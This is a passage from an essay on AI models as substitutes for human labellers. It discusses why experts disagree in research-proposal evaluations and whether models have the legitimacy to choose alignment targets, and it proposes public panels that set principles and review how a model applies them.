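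The transcripts show why experts disagree. In 17 percent of cases one expert had misread the proposal, and in 23 percent they made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would work. In another 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A more capable model could avoid the misreadings and perhaps make better predictions, but it couldn't settle how much novelty should count.

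Models do much better when experimental results determine their score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute for experiments, although the uncertainty is large (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

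Expert labels are therefore still valuable where nothing else can show whether a choice was good. Their value depends on what models can currently do, and it could shrink quickly. It also depends on the experts being right, which *TASTE* cannot test because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

### Who has the right to choose the target

Even if a language model overcame all these problems, people could still object that it has no authority to decide for them. An accurate opinion poll can predict an election but cannot replace it, because voters have a right to decide the outcome.

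For language models, the argument starts from choices that no fact can settle, such as how human a chatbot should seem or which requests it should refuse. Whoever makes these choices has power over the people who use the chatbot. If a developer leaves the choices to a language model, users have had no say, even if most of them would have chosen the same thing. According to this argument, the result is legitimate only if the people affected make these choices themselves.

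Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale compare AI companies with social media platforms, which presented the ranking of posts as neutral while deciding what billions of people saw. They argue that phrases such as "human values" are vague enough to leave the real decisions to the company, and that a written constitution does not solve this if the company writes it. They found only one attempt to involve the public in drafting a constitution for AI, and it included only people in the United States.

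One reply is that ordinary human labelling is not a democratic process either. Annotators have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and students from rich Western countries. They follow the company's instructions, and comparing responses gives them no way to separate their own taste from what they think would be good for everyone. Their choices are unstable, and people often fail to notice when the response they picked is swapped for another. If legitimacy requires real consent, most existing human labels don't meet that requirement.

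Defenders of human labels can fairly answer that a developer can recruit a more representative group of people, whereas even an accurate prediction by a model is not anyone's consent. But this argument supports a different kind of participation from the one annotators now have. A person paid to compare summaries according to a company's guidelines is, in Coyne's terms, extending the designers' judgement, and has no authority that would be lost if a model replaced them.

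A stronger reply is that people can choose the principles and let a model apply them to individual cases, much as courts apply the laws a legislature writes. Principles can express things a comparison cannot, such as the condition "unless the user asks". People can also debate principles before choosing them, which suits contested questions better than thousands of quick choices.

Much of the disagreement about a principle appears only when someone applies it. Nearly everyone wants factual answers, but people disagree about whether that means deferring to experts or presenting all sides. If the public chooses the principle but a developer's model applies it without review, the model determines what the principle means in practice. People therefore also need to see how the model judges contested cases, and to be able to change the principle or overrule the model.

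The argument from legitimacy supports having people choose the aims and review how a model interprets them. It gives little reason to collect human labels in bulk for questions with agreed answers, such as whether a summary is accurate. A panel could draft the principles and then review a few hundred of the model's decisions, mostly on topics where people disagree. Choosing the panel's members would be harder than collecting their labels, because a chatbot's users live in many countries and no existing body represents them all.
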